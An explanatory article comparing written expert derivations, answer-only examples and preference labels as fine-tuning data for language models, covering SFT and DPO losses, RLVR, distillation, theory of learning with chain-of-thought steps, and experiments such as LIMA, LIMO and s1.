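# Expert-written step-by-step derivations as fine-tuning data: quality, cost and scale

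## Written derivations, answers and preference labels as training data

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous quantity of ordinary text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions well. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Some of these examples are written derivations, in which a person, often an expert in the subject, sets out the steps from problem to answer. Writing a derivation takes far more work than writing only the answer or choosing the better of two responses. The argument for paying for derivations is that a modest number of good ones might teach a way of reasoning that also works on problems for which nobody has written a derivation. Judging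 this argument requires knowing what the cheaper kinds of data contain, which one small problem is enough to show.

### One problem in three formats

How many of the integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) are multiples of both, so adding 33 and 20 counts them twice. The answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

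An answer-only example contains only the question and the answer, "47". The annotator can use any method, and a second annotator can check the result quickly. But a wrong method can also produce 47. Someone who forgets the overlap gets 53, and if they also confuse which numbers to count and subtract 53 from 100, they get 47. Nothing in the example distinguishes this method from a correct one.

A written derivation might read as follows.

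> Every third integer is a multiple of 3, so there are 33 up to 100. Every fifth is a multiple of 5, so there are 20. The 6 multiples of 15 belong to both groups, so adding 33 and 20 counts them twice. The total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

To write a derivation, the annotator has to pick a method, put it into words and get every line right, and a checker has to read every line. This extra work records the step that transfers to other problems, which is subtracting whatever the two groups share. The same step solves the problem for 4 and 7, or for people who speak French or German.

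The third format is a preference pair: two responses to the same question, usually both sampled from a model, with a label marking the better one. Suppose response A ends "33 + 20 = 53" and response B ends "33 + 20 − 6 = 47". The annotator marks B and writes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, remark that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, agree, but add that comparisons may give less direct supervision. Comparisons can also be difficult to judge. Here, response A looks sensible, and an annotator who misses the double counting will label the pair badly. If both responses are wrong, the label identifies the less bad one but doesn't supply the right answer.

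### What the model learns from a derivation

A demonstration is a prompt together with a response for the model to imitate, whoever wrote the response. The answer-only example and the written derivation are both demonstrations, and a developer can use either for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each token of the response. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

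$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, $y_t$ is the response's *t*-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model with its current parameters θ, and the expectation is an average over the dataset. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model already gives it a probability near 1, and a lot if that probability is low.

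The sum has one or two terms for the answer-only example and several dozen for the derivation. Each term measures how well the model predicts a token given the expert's correct text before it. A model that tends to forget to subtract the overlap might give the minus sign after "33 + 20" a probability of 0.05, which adds about 3.0 to the loss, while a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1. The correction is therefore largest at the point where the model would have gone wrong. In the answer-only case, the same weakness appears only as a low probability on "47", which doesn't show which part of the model's processing needs to change.

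The formula also has drawbacks. It weights all tokens equally, so an unfamiliar turn of phrase adds as much to the loss as an unfamiliar step of reasoning, and part of the training goes into copying the expert's prose. During training the model always continues correct text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes.

The order of the steps and the answer in the training data also matters. In *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of fine-tuning on step-by-step text, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) find that most developers put the steps first so that the model can break the problem down before answering. Putting the answer first makes responses faster and prevents errors in early steps from leading to a wrong answer, but the model can't use the steps to work the answer out.

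### What the model learns from a preference

Preference tuning is training on preference data. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, so that the gap between two scores predicts which one annotators prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly:

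$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the model as it was after SFT. The ratio ρ measures how much more likely training has made a response. The function σ turns the comparison of the two ratios into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the model ranks the pair as the annotator did. The constant β controls how closely the model is held to the reference model. The larger β is, the less the model has to shift to fit the annotator's preference.

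At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, σ gives one half, and the loss is about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.49 when B becomes ten times as likely as it was and A a tenth as likely. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

If A and B share their opening words, as they do here up to "33 + 20", those words contribute equally to both ratios and cancel, so only the later words affect the update. A closely matched pair can therefore locate a mistake about as precisely as a derivation can. If the responses differ from the first word, the single judgment is spread over every word. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the responses, it can fall while both become less likely, provided A's probability falls faster, whereas SFT on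 B always makes B more likely.

### Training without paying for derivations

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes the steps itself. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the result. On the divisibility problem, the model would write many attempts, a program would compare each final number with 47, and training would make the matching attempts more probable, again with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A person has to supply only the answer-only example, which showed the model little when used as a demonstration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, database lookups and games as suitable domains. The one remaining failure it names is a response that passes the check without being right,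 as the two-mistake route to 47 would. The model also has to succeed sometimes, since there is nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a batch is wrong.

The best-known demonstration that this can work without human-written solutions is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when the most common of several sampled answers was used. The model's outputs were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek brought back a supervised fine-tuning stage for the full R1 model, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

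Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The loss is the SFT loss above, but the teacher writes *y*. The student learns to copy a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer, rather than a person's derivation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a family of smaller models on roughly 800,000 samples curated with R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that this worked better for small models than reinforcement learning alone. Developers often discard traces whose final answer fails a check. Chen and colleagues warn that the remaining traces pass on the teacher's biases. The method also requires a teacher that can already do the task.

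Experts can also be paid to judge steps they did not write. The same survey describes PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of individual solution steps, which developers used to train a reward model that scores reasoning step by step.

### Human reasons as training data, 2007 to 2021

The idea that annotators should explain their labels is older than large language models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An annotator highlighted the phrases that supported each label. The researchers then deleted a highlighted phrase and required the classifier to be less sure of the shortened review than of the original. They described the benefit as a shortcut through "credit assignment", the problem of working out which of an example's many features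 were responsible for its label.

Highlighting phrases in 1,600 training reviews raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and using only half the highlights still gave 91.7%. The paper framed the question in terms of annotator time. Three of the four timed annotators took roughly twice as long when they marked phrases as well as the verdict, and the fourth took about four and a half times as long. At double the time per review, 800 reviews with highlights take about as long as 1,600 without, and they gave slightly higher accuracy, 89.3% against 88.5%. The experiments did not establish that more highlights help significantly more than more reviews.

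Highlights mark evidence but don't explain it. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to add explanations in their own words to a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One explanation was that leaning over a truck implies touching it. Quality was hard to control. The researchers automatically blocked copied text and had 11% of the explanations redone because they followed an uninformative template, but they still found an error rate of 9.62% when they manually checked 1,000 examples.

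Training a model to explain its labels did not make the labels more accurate. It scored 83.96%, against 84.01% for a model trained without explanations. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems, because the part of the network that chose the label never read the explanation. However, when the label depended on a generated explanation, accuracy fell to about 81.7%. That change did improve the explanations. In a small manual check, the share of correct ones among correctly labelled pairs rose from about 35% to 64%.

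Mathematics gave written steps a more obvious job. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, assembled 12,500 competition problems with full solutions, 7,500 of them for training. These are hard enough that a student who disliked mathematics got 8 out of 20 and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 6.9% in its 1.5-billion-parameter version after training on answers and solutions together, and 6.3% after training on answers alone. When it had to write out a solution before answering, it dropped to 5.3%. The researchers suspected a snowball effect, in which an early mistake derails the text after it. That is the gap between continuing an expert's lines and continuing one's own. (The dataset has since had legal trouble: Hugging Face's *Access to this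 dataset has been disabled* cites a takedown notice, and Art of Problem Solving (2025), a mathematics education company, alleged that the problems came from its own teaching platform.)

Later that year OpenAI released GSM8K, where training on written-out steps greatly improved accuracy, unlike on MATH. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired contractors to write 8,500 school-level word problems, each with a solution of two to eight steps in plain language. Other workers solved every problem again, and the team repaired or dropped those where the answers disagreed. When workers checked a subset a second time, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on the full solutions, but 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. The most likely reason for the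 difference from MATH is that the steps were easy enough for the model to get right, especially with a calculator doing the arithmetic.

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times as much data to reach 80%. Repeated passes over the same data kept improving the accuracy of a single guess but lowered the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right (pass@100). So rather than rely on more written solutions, they trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of 100 sampled solutions. They labeled its training examples as right or wrong by final answer alone. With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one. They noted that some attempts reached the right answer by flawed reasoning and were still labeled right, a weakness that RLVR shares.

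GSM8K and MATH have long been too easy for leading models. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first score above 90% on GSM8K to about three years after that benchmark's release, and near-perfect accuracy on MATH to December 2024. Researchers still use the two datasets' training sets as a source of human-written solutions to compare with other data on small models, as Chandra and colleagues do. The people who wrote those solutions were not all experts in any strict sense, since a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in GSM8K.

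The proposal to buy expert derivations conflates three questions. The first is how many examples a model needs before it generalizes the pattern, which can be tested with text from any source. The second is who should write the examples. If a thousand reasoning traces from a stronger model are enough, that answers the first question but gives no reason to hire a mathematician. The third is whether the money would be better spent on preference labels, checkable answers for RLVR or samples from another model. Derivations can be excellent training data and still cost too much compared with these alternatives.

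## Why showing the steps can reduce the number of examples needed

A small number of derivations might be enough for either of two reasons. The steps may make a new skill easier to learn by breaking one hard problem into many easy ones, or the base model may already have the skill and the derivations only get the model to use it. Both can be true at once, but they call for buying different data. If the model learns the skill from the steps, their content matters and someone has to know how to write them. If it already has the skill, a short prompt or another model's text might work as well as an expert's derivation.

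### Finding ten hidden positions

The standard example for the learning account is hidden parity. Someone secretly picks 10 positions out of 30. For any string of 30 zeros and ones, the answer is 1 if an odd number of the secret positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their answers and has to work out which positions were picked.

There are 30,045,015 ways to choose 10 positions from 30. Any two choices give different answers on exactly half of all strings, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. Since 2^25 is about 33.6 million, about 25 examples are enough in principle to identify the correct choice, and a few more make it nearly certain.

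Finding the subset is hard for gradient descent, which makes small changes that reduce the loss and so needs partly correct guesses to score better than wrong ones. With parity they don't, because a guess with nine of the ten positions right agrees with the true answer half the time, the same as a guess with none right. About *k* log *n* examples contain enough information to identify *k* hidden positions among *n*, but an algorithm that can only query noisy averages over the data needs on the order of *n^k* queries (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022). For 10 positions among 30, *n^k* is about 6 × 10^14.

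This is a weakness of one family of algorithms. If the answers contain no errors, each example is a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly. Neural networks don't do that, but in experiments with up to 30 bits and four hidden positions, Barak and colleagues found that many kinds of network still learned the parity, usually after a long stretch with no visible improvement.

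Now suppose each example also shows the running parity, which is the parity of the bits at the secret positions reached so far. Here is a five-bit case where positions 2 and 4 are secret.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What the learner can conclude | nothing | counts | doesn't count | counts | nothing |

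Wherever the bit is 1, the running parity changes if the position counts and stays the same if it doesn't. A 0 bit leaves the parity unchanged either way, so it doesn't show whether the position counts. With 30 positions and eight random examples, the chance that a given position is 0 every time is 1/256, so the chance that all 30 can be identified this way is (255/256)^30, or about 0.89. A learner who also knows that exactly ten positions count can usually work out any that remain, which raises the chance above 0.99.

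Showing the steps cuts the number of examples needed from 25 to eight, a useful but modest reduction. The larger gain is in computation, because the steps replace a search through 30 million subsets with 30 separate yes-or-no questions, and each correct answer now lowers the loss.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, tried this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used more compact steps, which gave the parity after each secret position, always in the same order. On 100-bit strings, a one-layer transformer trained without steps failed to learn within the example limit when there were four or more secret positions. With steps, it learned every case they tried, from 20 secret positions to all 100. They also proved that for a network with limited memory and a fixed number of passes over the data, the number of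 examples needed without steps grows exponentially with the number of secret positions. With steps, the number needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the string.

The number of examples needed without steps depends on how many passes the training allows. With 20 bits and six secret positions, most of the networks reached perfect accuracy without steps on 10,000 examples, given up to 1,000 passes. With steps, five passes were enough. Steps therefore partly save computation, and a developer might prefer to pay for that computation instead of the steps. But repetition is not a reliable substitute, since one network that succeeded on 50,000 repeated examples failed on a million.

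Other proofs support the same conclusion. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) showed that training with intermediate steps can take a polynomial number of updates where training without them takes an exponential number. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) showed that a simplified transformer can learn a hidden parity in a single update when the loss covers every intermediate result. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable bound for the parity of all the input bits.

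### Formal results beyond parity

Parity is a hand-picked case, so results for it may not generalize. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study how much steps help in general. In their model, a fixed rule reads the text so far and produces the next token. Applying it *T* times gives *T* tokens, the last of which is the answer. The learner knows a class of rules that contains this one, and sees prompts with either the answer alone or all *T* tokens.

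They measure the richness of the class by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. To get an error rate of at most ε, with a chance of at most δ of failing to do so, the following numbers of examples are enough:

$$m_{\text{answers}} = O\!\left(\frac{T\,d\,\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),\qquad m_{\text{steps}} = O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log T\,\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

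For a derivation of 1,000 tokens, *T* is 1,000 and log *T* (to base 2) is about 10. The difference comes from the number of texts on which the rule's behaviour matters. When the steps are visible, these are only the *mT* partial texts in the *m* examples, but when the steps are hidden, each prompt could have led through any of roughly 2^*T* intermediate strings.

In the worst case, answer-only learning needs a number of examples proportional to *T*. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that almost any rate of growth between constant and linear can occur with answers only. They also removed the log *T* from the bound for learning with steps, so the number of examples needed with steps need not depend on length at all. The number of examples a long derivation saves can therefore range from almost none to very many, depending on the task,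 and can't be predicted from its length alone.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that the biggest advantage may be computational, as it was for parity. One of their examples is a rule that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the last few bits crosses a threshold. Linear programming can recover a suitable rule in polynomial time from examples that include the steps, but no polynomial-time method can do so from the answers alone if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as people think.

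None of this measures how informative a particular kind of step is. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, supply such a measure. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for step-by-step text.) Take every rule *h* in a class *H* whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time, and ask how often it would nevertheless match the true rule $h_*$ on both steps and answer:

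$$I(\varepsilon)=\min_{h\,:\,\text{error}(h)>\varepsilon}\;-\log\Pr_x\big[h \text{ and } h_* \text{ give the same steps and answer on } x\big].$$

For a finite class, (log|*H*| + log(1/δ)) / *I*(ε) examples are enough. In the parity problem, a wrong subset fits an answer-only example with probability 1/2. The closest wrong subset has one secret position replaced by an incorrect one, and it fits an example with steps only if the bits at both positions are 0, which has probability 1/4. Since log 4 is twice log 2, the formula gives half as many examples with steps, 14 instead of 28 for a failure chance of 0.11. The direct count with steps is lower, at eight, because the formula uses the closest subset's probability of 1/4 for every wrong subset, although most differ in far more than two positions.

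Steps unrelated to the answer add nothing by this measure, and a step that stated the whole rule would make one example enough. Steps never increase the number of examples needed, provided the learner's class of possible rules includes one that produces both the steps and the answers.

The theorems mostly assume that one fixed rule generated every demonstration without mistakes and that the learner could represent that rule exactly. Joshi and colleagues also require the same rule to apply at every step. If each step could follow its own rule, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to *T* even with the steps visible. A mathematician's derivations satisfy these conditions only loosely at best.

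### Selecting a skill the base model already has

The best-known version of the selection account is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) define it in *LIMA* as the claim that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They reason that if this training is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough, and they tested this with 1,000 demonstrations.

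Taken literally, the hypothesis is mostly about formats. Derivations are supposed to improve reasoning, so the selection account needs a stronger claim, that the base model can already reason through the problem and only has to be prompted to do so. A claim about "capabilities" is also hard to test when nobody has defined them.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a length. The complexity of a task, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score δ:

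$$C(\text{task},\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would require a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with access to it. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers built programs and measured their lengths, which gives upper bounds. A program could contain a prompt, a fine-tuning dataset or a set of weight changes. Standard Python libraries didn't count toward its length.

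On GSM8K, the school-level word problems described earlier, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. The measured sizes include these:

| Base model and task | Program length | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, GSM8K | 5 million bits (0.6 MB) | 67.6%, its best |
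| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4%, its best |
| Olmo3 7B, English to French | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |

BLEU scores the overlap with reference translations. In the first row, a few hundred bytes can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model. The SmolLM3 row fits the hypothesis much less well, since 50 billion bits is about enough to store all 3 billion of the model's parameters at 16 bits each. After its developers fine-tuned it, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. But that fine-tuning included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the change.

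The researchers measured datasets by using the model itself to compress each batch of examples. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, which is the token's contribution to the SFT loss in different units. So the better the model predicts a derivation's tokens, the fewer bits the derivation takes.

Critics of the original hypothesis had pointed out that scores on many tasks keep improving as the fine-tuning set grows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that their definition includes a target score because a short program can achieve most of the improvement even if the last few points require a much longer one. That seems right, but it also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because they decline to say how short the program must be, or how high the score, for adaptation to count as superficial.

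A bigger problem for the case for small datasets is that their measure counts the length of the finished program but leaves out the search for it. A short program therefore doesn't show that a few demonstrations would be enough to produce it. In the hidden parity task, for example, if a model already knows how to compute parities, the shortest program only has to list the ten positions, which takes only about 25 bits. Yet gradient descent may need an impractically large number of answer-only examples to find those bits.

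### When to discard examples

If small datasets can work, a developer with a large one has to decide whether to use all of it. LIMO and s1, two 2025 projects on mathematical reasoning, got good results by training on small sets of difficult problems selected from large pools. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) work out when this kind of selection should help, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

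Each input is a random point in a high-dimensional space, and its correct label depends on which side of a boundary it lies. A "generator" labels the training data using its own, possibly inaccurate, boundary. A "pruner" uses another boundary to judge which points are hard, meaning close to the boundary. The generator's quality ρ is the cosine of the angle between its boundary and the true one, and its error rate is arccos(ρ)/π. At ρ = 1 it makes no mistakes, and at ρ = 0.9 it mislabels about 14% of points. The learner then fits a linear classifier to the points the pruner keeps.

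If a developer with abundant data and an excellent pruner has to discard a fixed share of the examples, keeping the hard ones is best when the generator is also excellent, and keeping the easy ones is best when it is poor. In simulations of four combinations of scarce or abundant data and accurate or inaccurate labels, pruning beat keeping everything only when data were abundant and labels were accurate. Intuitively, hard examples show exactly where the boundary runs, but a learner with little data also needs the easy ones, and a poor generator is most likely to mislabel examples near the boundary.

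Dohmatob and colleagues found a similar switch in image classification. Keeping easy images worked better when the model that labelled and selected the images had trained on 160,000 examples, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. They also use the theory to explain two seemingly conflicting results in mathematical reasoning. Training on 1,000 selected examples can beat training on the full pool on AIME as a whole, but accuracy on the hardest AIME questions rises from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They suggest this is because the base model is already strong on typical questions and weak on the hardest ones.

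I would not base a spending decision on that last step, because the analogy is loose. In the theory, the generator is whoever labels the training data, but in LIMO and s1 a different, stronger model wrote the solutions. The datasets in the comparison on hard questions also come from different sources, and one with 10,000 examples beat one with 114,000.

The theory's most relevant result for expert derivations is probably that when data are scarce, it is best to keep all of them. Expert derivations are scarce because they are expensive. A developer who paid for 59,000 derivations and trained on only the best 1,000 would save computation but none of the experts' time. However, one version of the pruning rule selects problems without using their labels. A developer can apply a rule of that kind before anyone writes a solution, and pay only for solutions to the problems that pass.

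### Where each account breaks down

The learning account applies only if the learner can carry out each step. Suppose the parity examples showed the running parity only after positions 10, 20 and 30. Each example would still contain more information than a bare answer, but every step would be a hidden parity over ten bits, with up to 1,024 candidate subsets. Learning each one by gradient descent would be a smaller version of the original problem. Expert solutions that skip steps may create the same difficulty for a model that can't fill the gaps.

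Altabaa and colleagues describe a more extreme failure. Suppose one of the rules a learner can choose from gets every answer right, but none of them ever reproduces the demonstrated steps. Every rule then scores equally badly when judged on steps and answer together, so training on the steps gives no guarantee, even if the derivations are flawless. Training on the answers alone would have worked.

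Derivations from several experts can also be harder to learn from than derivations from one. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) considers demonstrations from several sources that all reach the same correct answer by different steps. Learning from one consistent source can be easy while learning from the mixture is as hard as breaking a cryptographic scheme, even though a filtered, uniform subset of the mixture would have been enough. These are worst-case constructions, and ordinary mathematical prose is unlikely to be this difficult to learn from, but they give some reason to agree on a style of derivation before hiring several people to write them.

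The selection account predicts that fine-tuning will fail when the base model lacks the skill, since there is nothing to select. The clearest evidence is a control run by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, in which Olmo3 7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K when they started from randomly initialized weights instead of pretrained ones. GPT-2's poor results on MATH fit this pattern, although a model that small may also have failed to learn from the solutions for other reasons.

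Selection can't be the full explanation, though. A model couldn't have learned from pretraining text which positions someone had secretly picked, and Wen and colleagues' transformers, which had no pretraining at all, still learned from the steps. Most real cases probably involve both selection and new learning. A base model might know all the algebra in a derivation but not the trick that makes the problem tractable. It would then learn the trick from the derivation, while the familiar lines would select skills it already had. Sampling the base model many times gives a rough indication of the balance. If it sometimes produces a sound solution by itself, selection is a plausible explanation for any later improvement. If hundreds of attempts contain nothing close, the model will have to learn something new from the derivations, and a thousand of them may be too few.

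### How errors compound over a long derivation

A model trained to imitate steps builds on its own earlier steps when it solves a problem, so it can carry errors forward in a way that a model trained to imitate only answers doesn't. If each step independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, an eight-step solution would be free of errors 92% of the time and a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. To get the 100-step solution right 90% of the time, the model would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

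A flawed derivation can still end in the right answer. In the parity problem, one mistake inverts every later value until a second mistake inverts them back. With a 1% chance of error at each of 30 steps, about 74% of derivations would contain no mistakes, and about 77% would reach the right answer.

The assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic. A model that has learned the rule applies it correctly at every step, while one that has misjudged position 7 goes wrong there. A longer derivation also gives the model more practice at the same rule. This is how Hanneke and colleagues can prove that the number of examples needn't grow with length, even though a longer derivation has more places to fail.

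Length can still matter for a single model. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) count a derivation as failed if any token is wrong. For some classes, a model that fits every training derivation can fail on new problems at a rate that grows with the logarithm of the derivation's length, *T*. To address this, they train several models on random resamples of the data and let them vote on each token. Different models tend to go wrong at different steps, so most of them are right at any given step. This takes about log₂(2*T*/δ) models, where δ is the chance of failure. For a 1,000-token derivation and a 5% chance of failure, that is 16 models.

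These guarantees leave out the hardest part of the practical problem, which is how a model behaves after it makes a mistake. The proofs count a derivation as lost at its first wrong token, so they only cover a model that is continuing correct text. A model trained only on correct lines has had no practice at noticing a slip and going back, as people often do in long calculations. Researchers call this weakness exposure bias. Kim and Suzuki note that developers often respond by mixing the model's own outputs into training. They also proved that their simplified transformer can learn parity efficiently from its own intermediate results, provided that extra data let it check whether each one is sound.

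Hanneke and colleagues open their paper by contrasting reading a master's polished proofs with watching the master work, false starts included. Most written derivations are polished. An expert could include a plausible wrong turn and its correction to show the model how to recover, but plain SFT would also raise the probability of the wrong turn.

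## Experiments on how many demonstrations are enough

No theorem gives the number of derivations a particular model needs, so researchers have trained models on sets of different sizes and compared the results. In the best-known experiments, models improved greatly after training on about 1,000 demonstrations. In later experiments, training on several thousand gave better results on harder problems. Other models wrote most or all of the demonstrations in nearly all the reasoning experiments, so the results are mainly evidence about how many to use.

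### A chat assistant from 1,000 examples

To make LIMA, the 2023 model behind the superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in all. Internet users had written 750 of them: 400 answers from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 wikiHow articles and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200 answers themselves, in a uniform tone. They took only highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and filtered out any that were very short, very long or in the first person.

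Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of the April 2023 versions of other assistants. They judged LIMA's response equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because Alpaca started from the same base model but trained on 52,000 examples. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, but Alpaca's examples came from another model, so the two datasets differed in quality as well as size.

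Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effects of data quality, diversity and quantity by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and having ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6. The model scored half a point higher when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than on 2,000 unfiltered ones. It also scored higher with the filtered answers than with 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Increasing the number of filtered answers up to 16-fold made no clear difference. This last result comes from one small model, one source of data and a grader of helpfulness, so it is too narrow to show that quantity doesn't matter in general, although it is often quoted that way. It also doesn't show how more data would affect performance on problems with right and wrong answers.

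The paper's best evidence for the selection account comes from even fewer examples. LIMA's fine-tuning data contained no conversations, and the model lost track within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained it again, the share of responses they rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless listed the mental effort of writing good examples as the main limitation of their approach.

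### The same idea applied to mathematics

LIMO and s1, both from early 2025, tested whether about 1,000 demonstrations could also improve mathematical reasoning. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, rather than a base model.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) began with tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, solved too often. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems. They gathered official solutions where these existed, added some by human experts and AI specialists, and sampled others from R1 and several Qwen models. They discarded solutions with wrong answers and, from the rest, selected those that explained the difficult steps at length and checked intermediate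 results often. Because they selected from human and machine solutions together, LIMO's overall score can't show which kind was responsible for it.

The s1 dataset involved less human writing. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, write a trace for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. They set aside 384 from sources they trusted and dropped any of the rest that either of two Qwen models could solve, leaving 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a topic at random and a question within it, favouring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000.

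The original question pool for s1 included 182 probability questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams, with handwritten solutions, but Muennighoff and colleagues trained on Gemini's traces even for these. They also kept traces with wrong answers because they wanted to capture the reasoning process, and by their own grading only 53.6% of the final 1,000 were correct. The method's preference for long traces would be hard to copy with human writers, because nobody knows how long a derivation will be until someone has written it.

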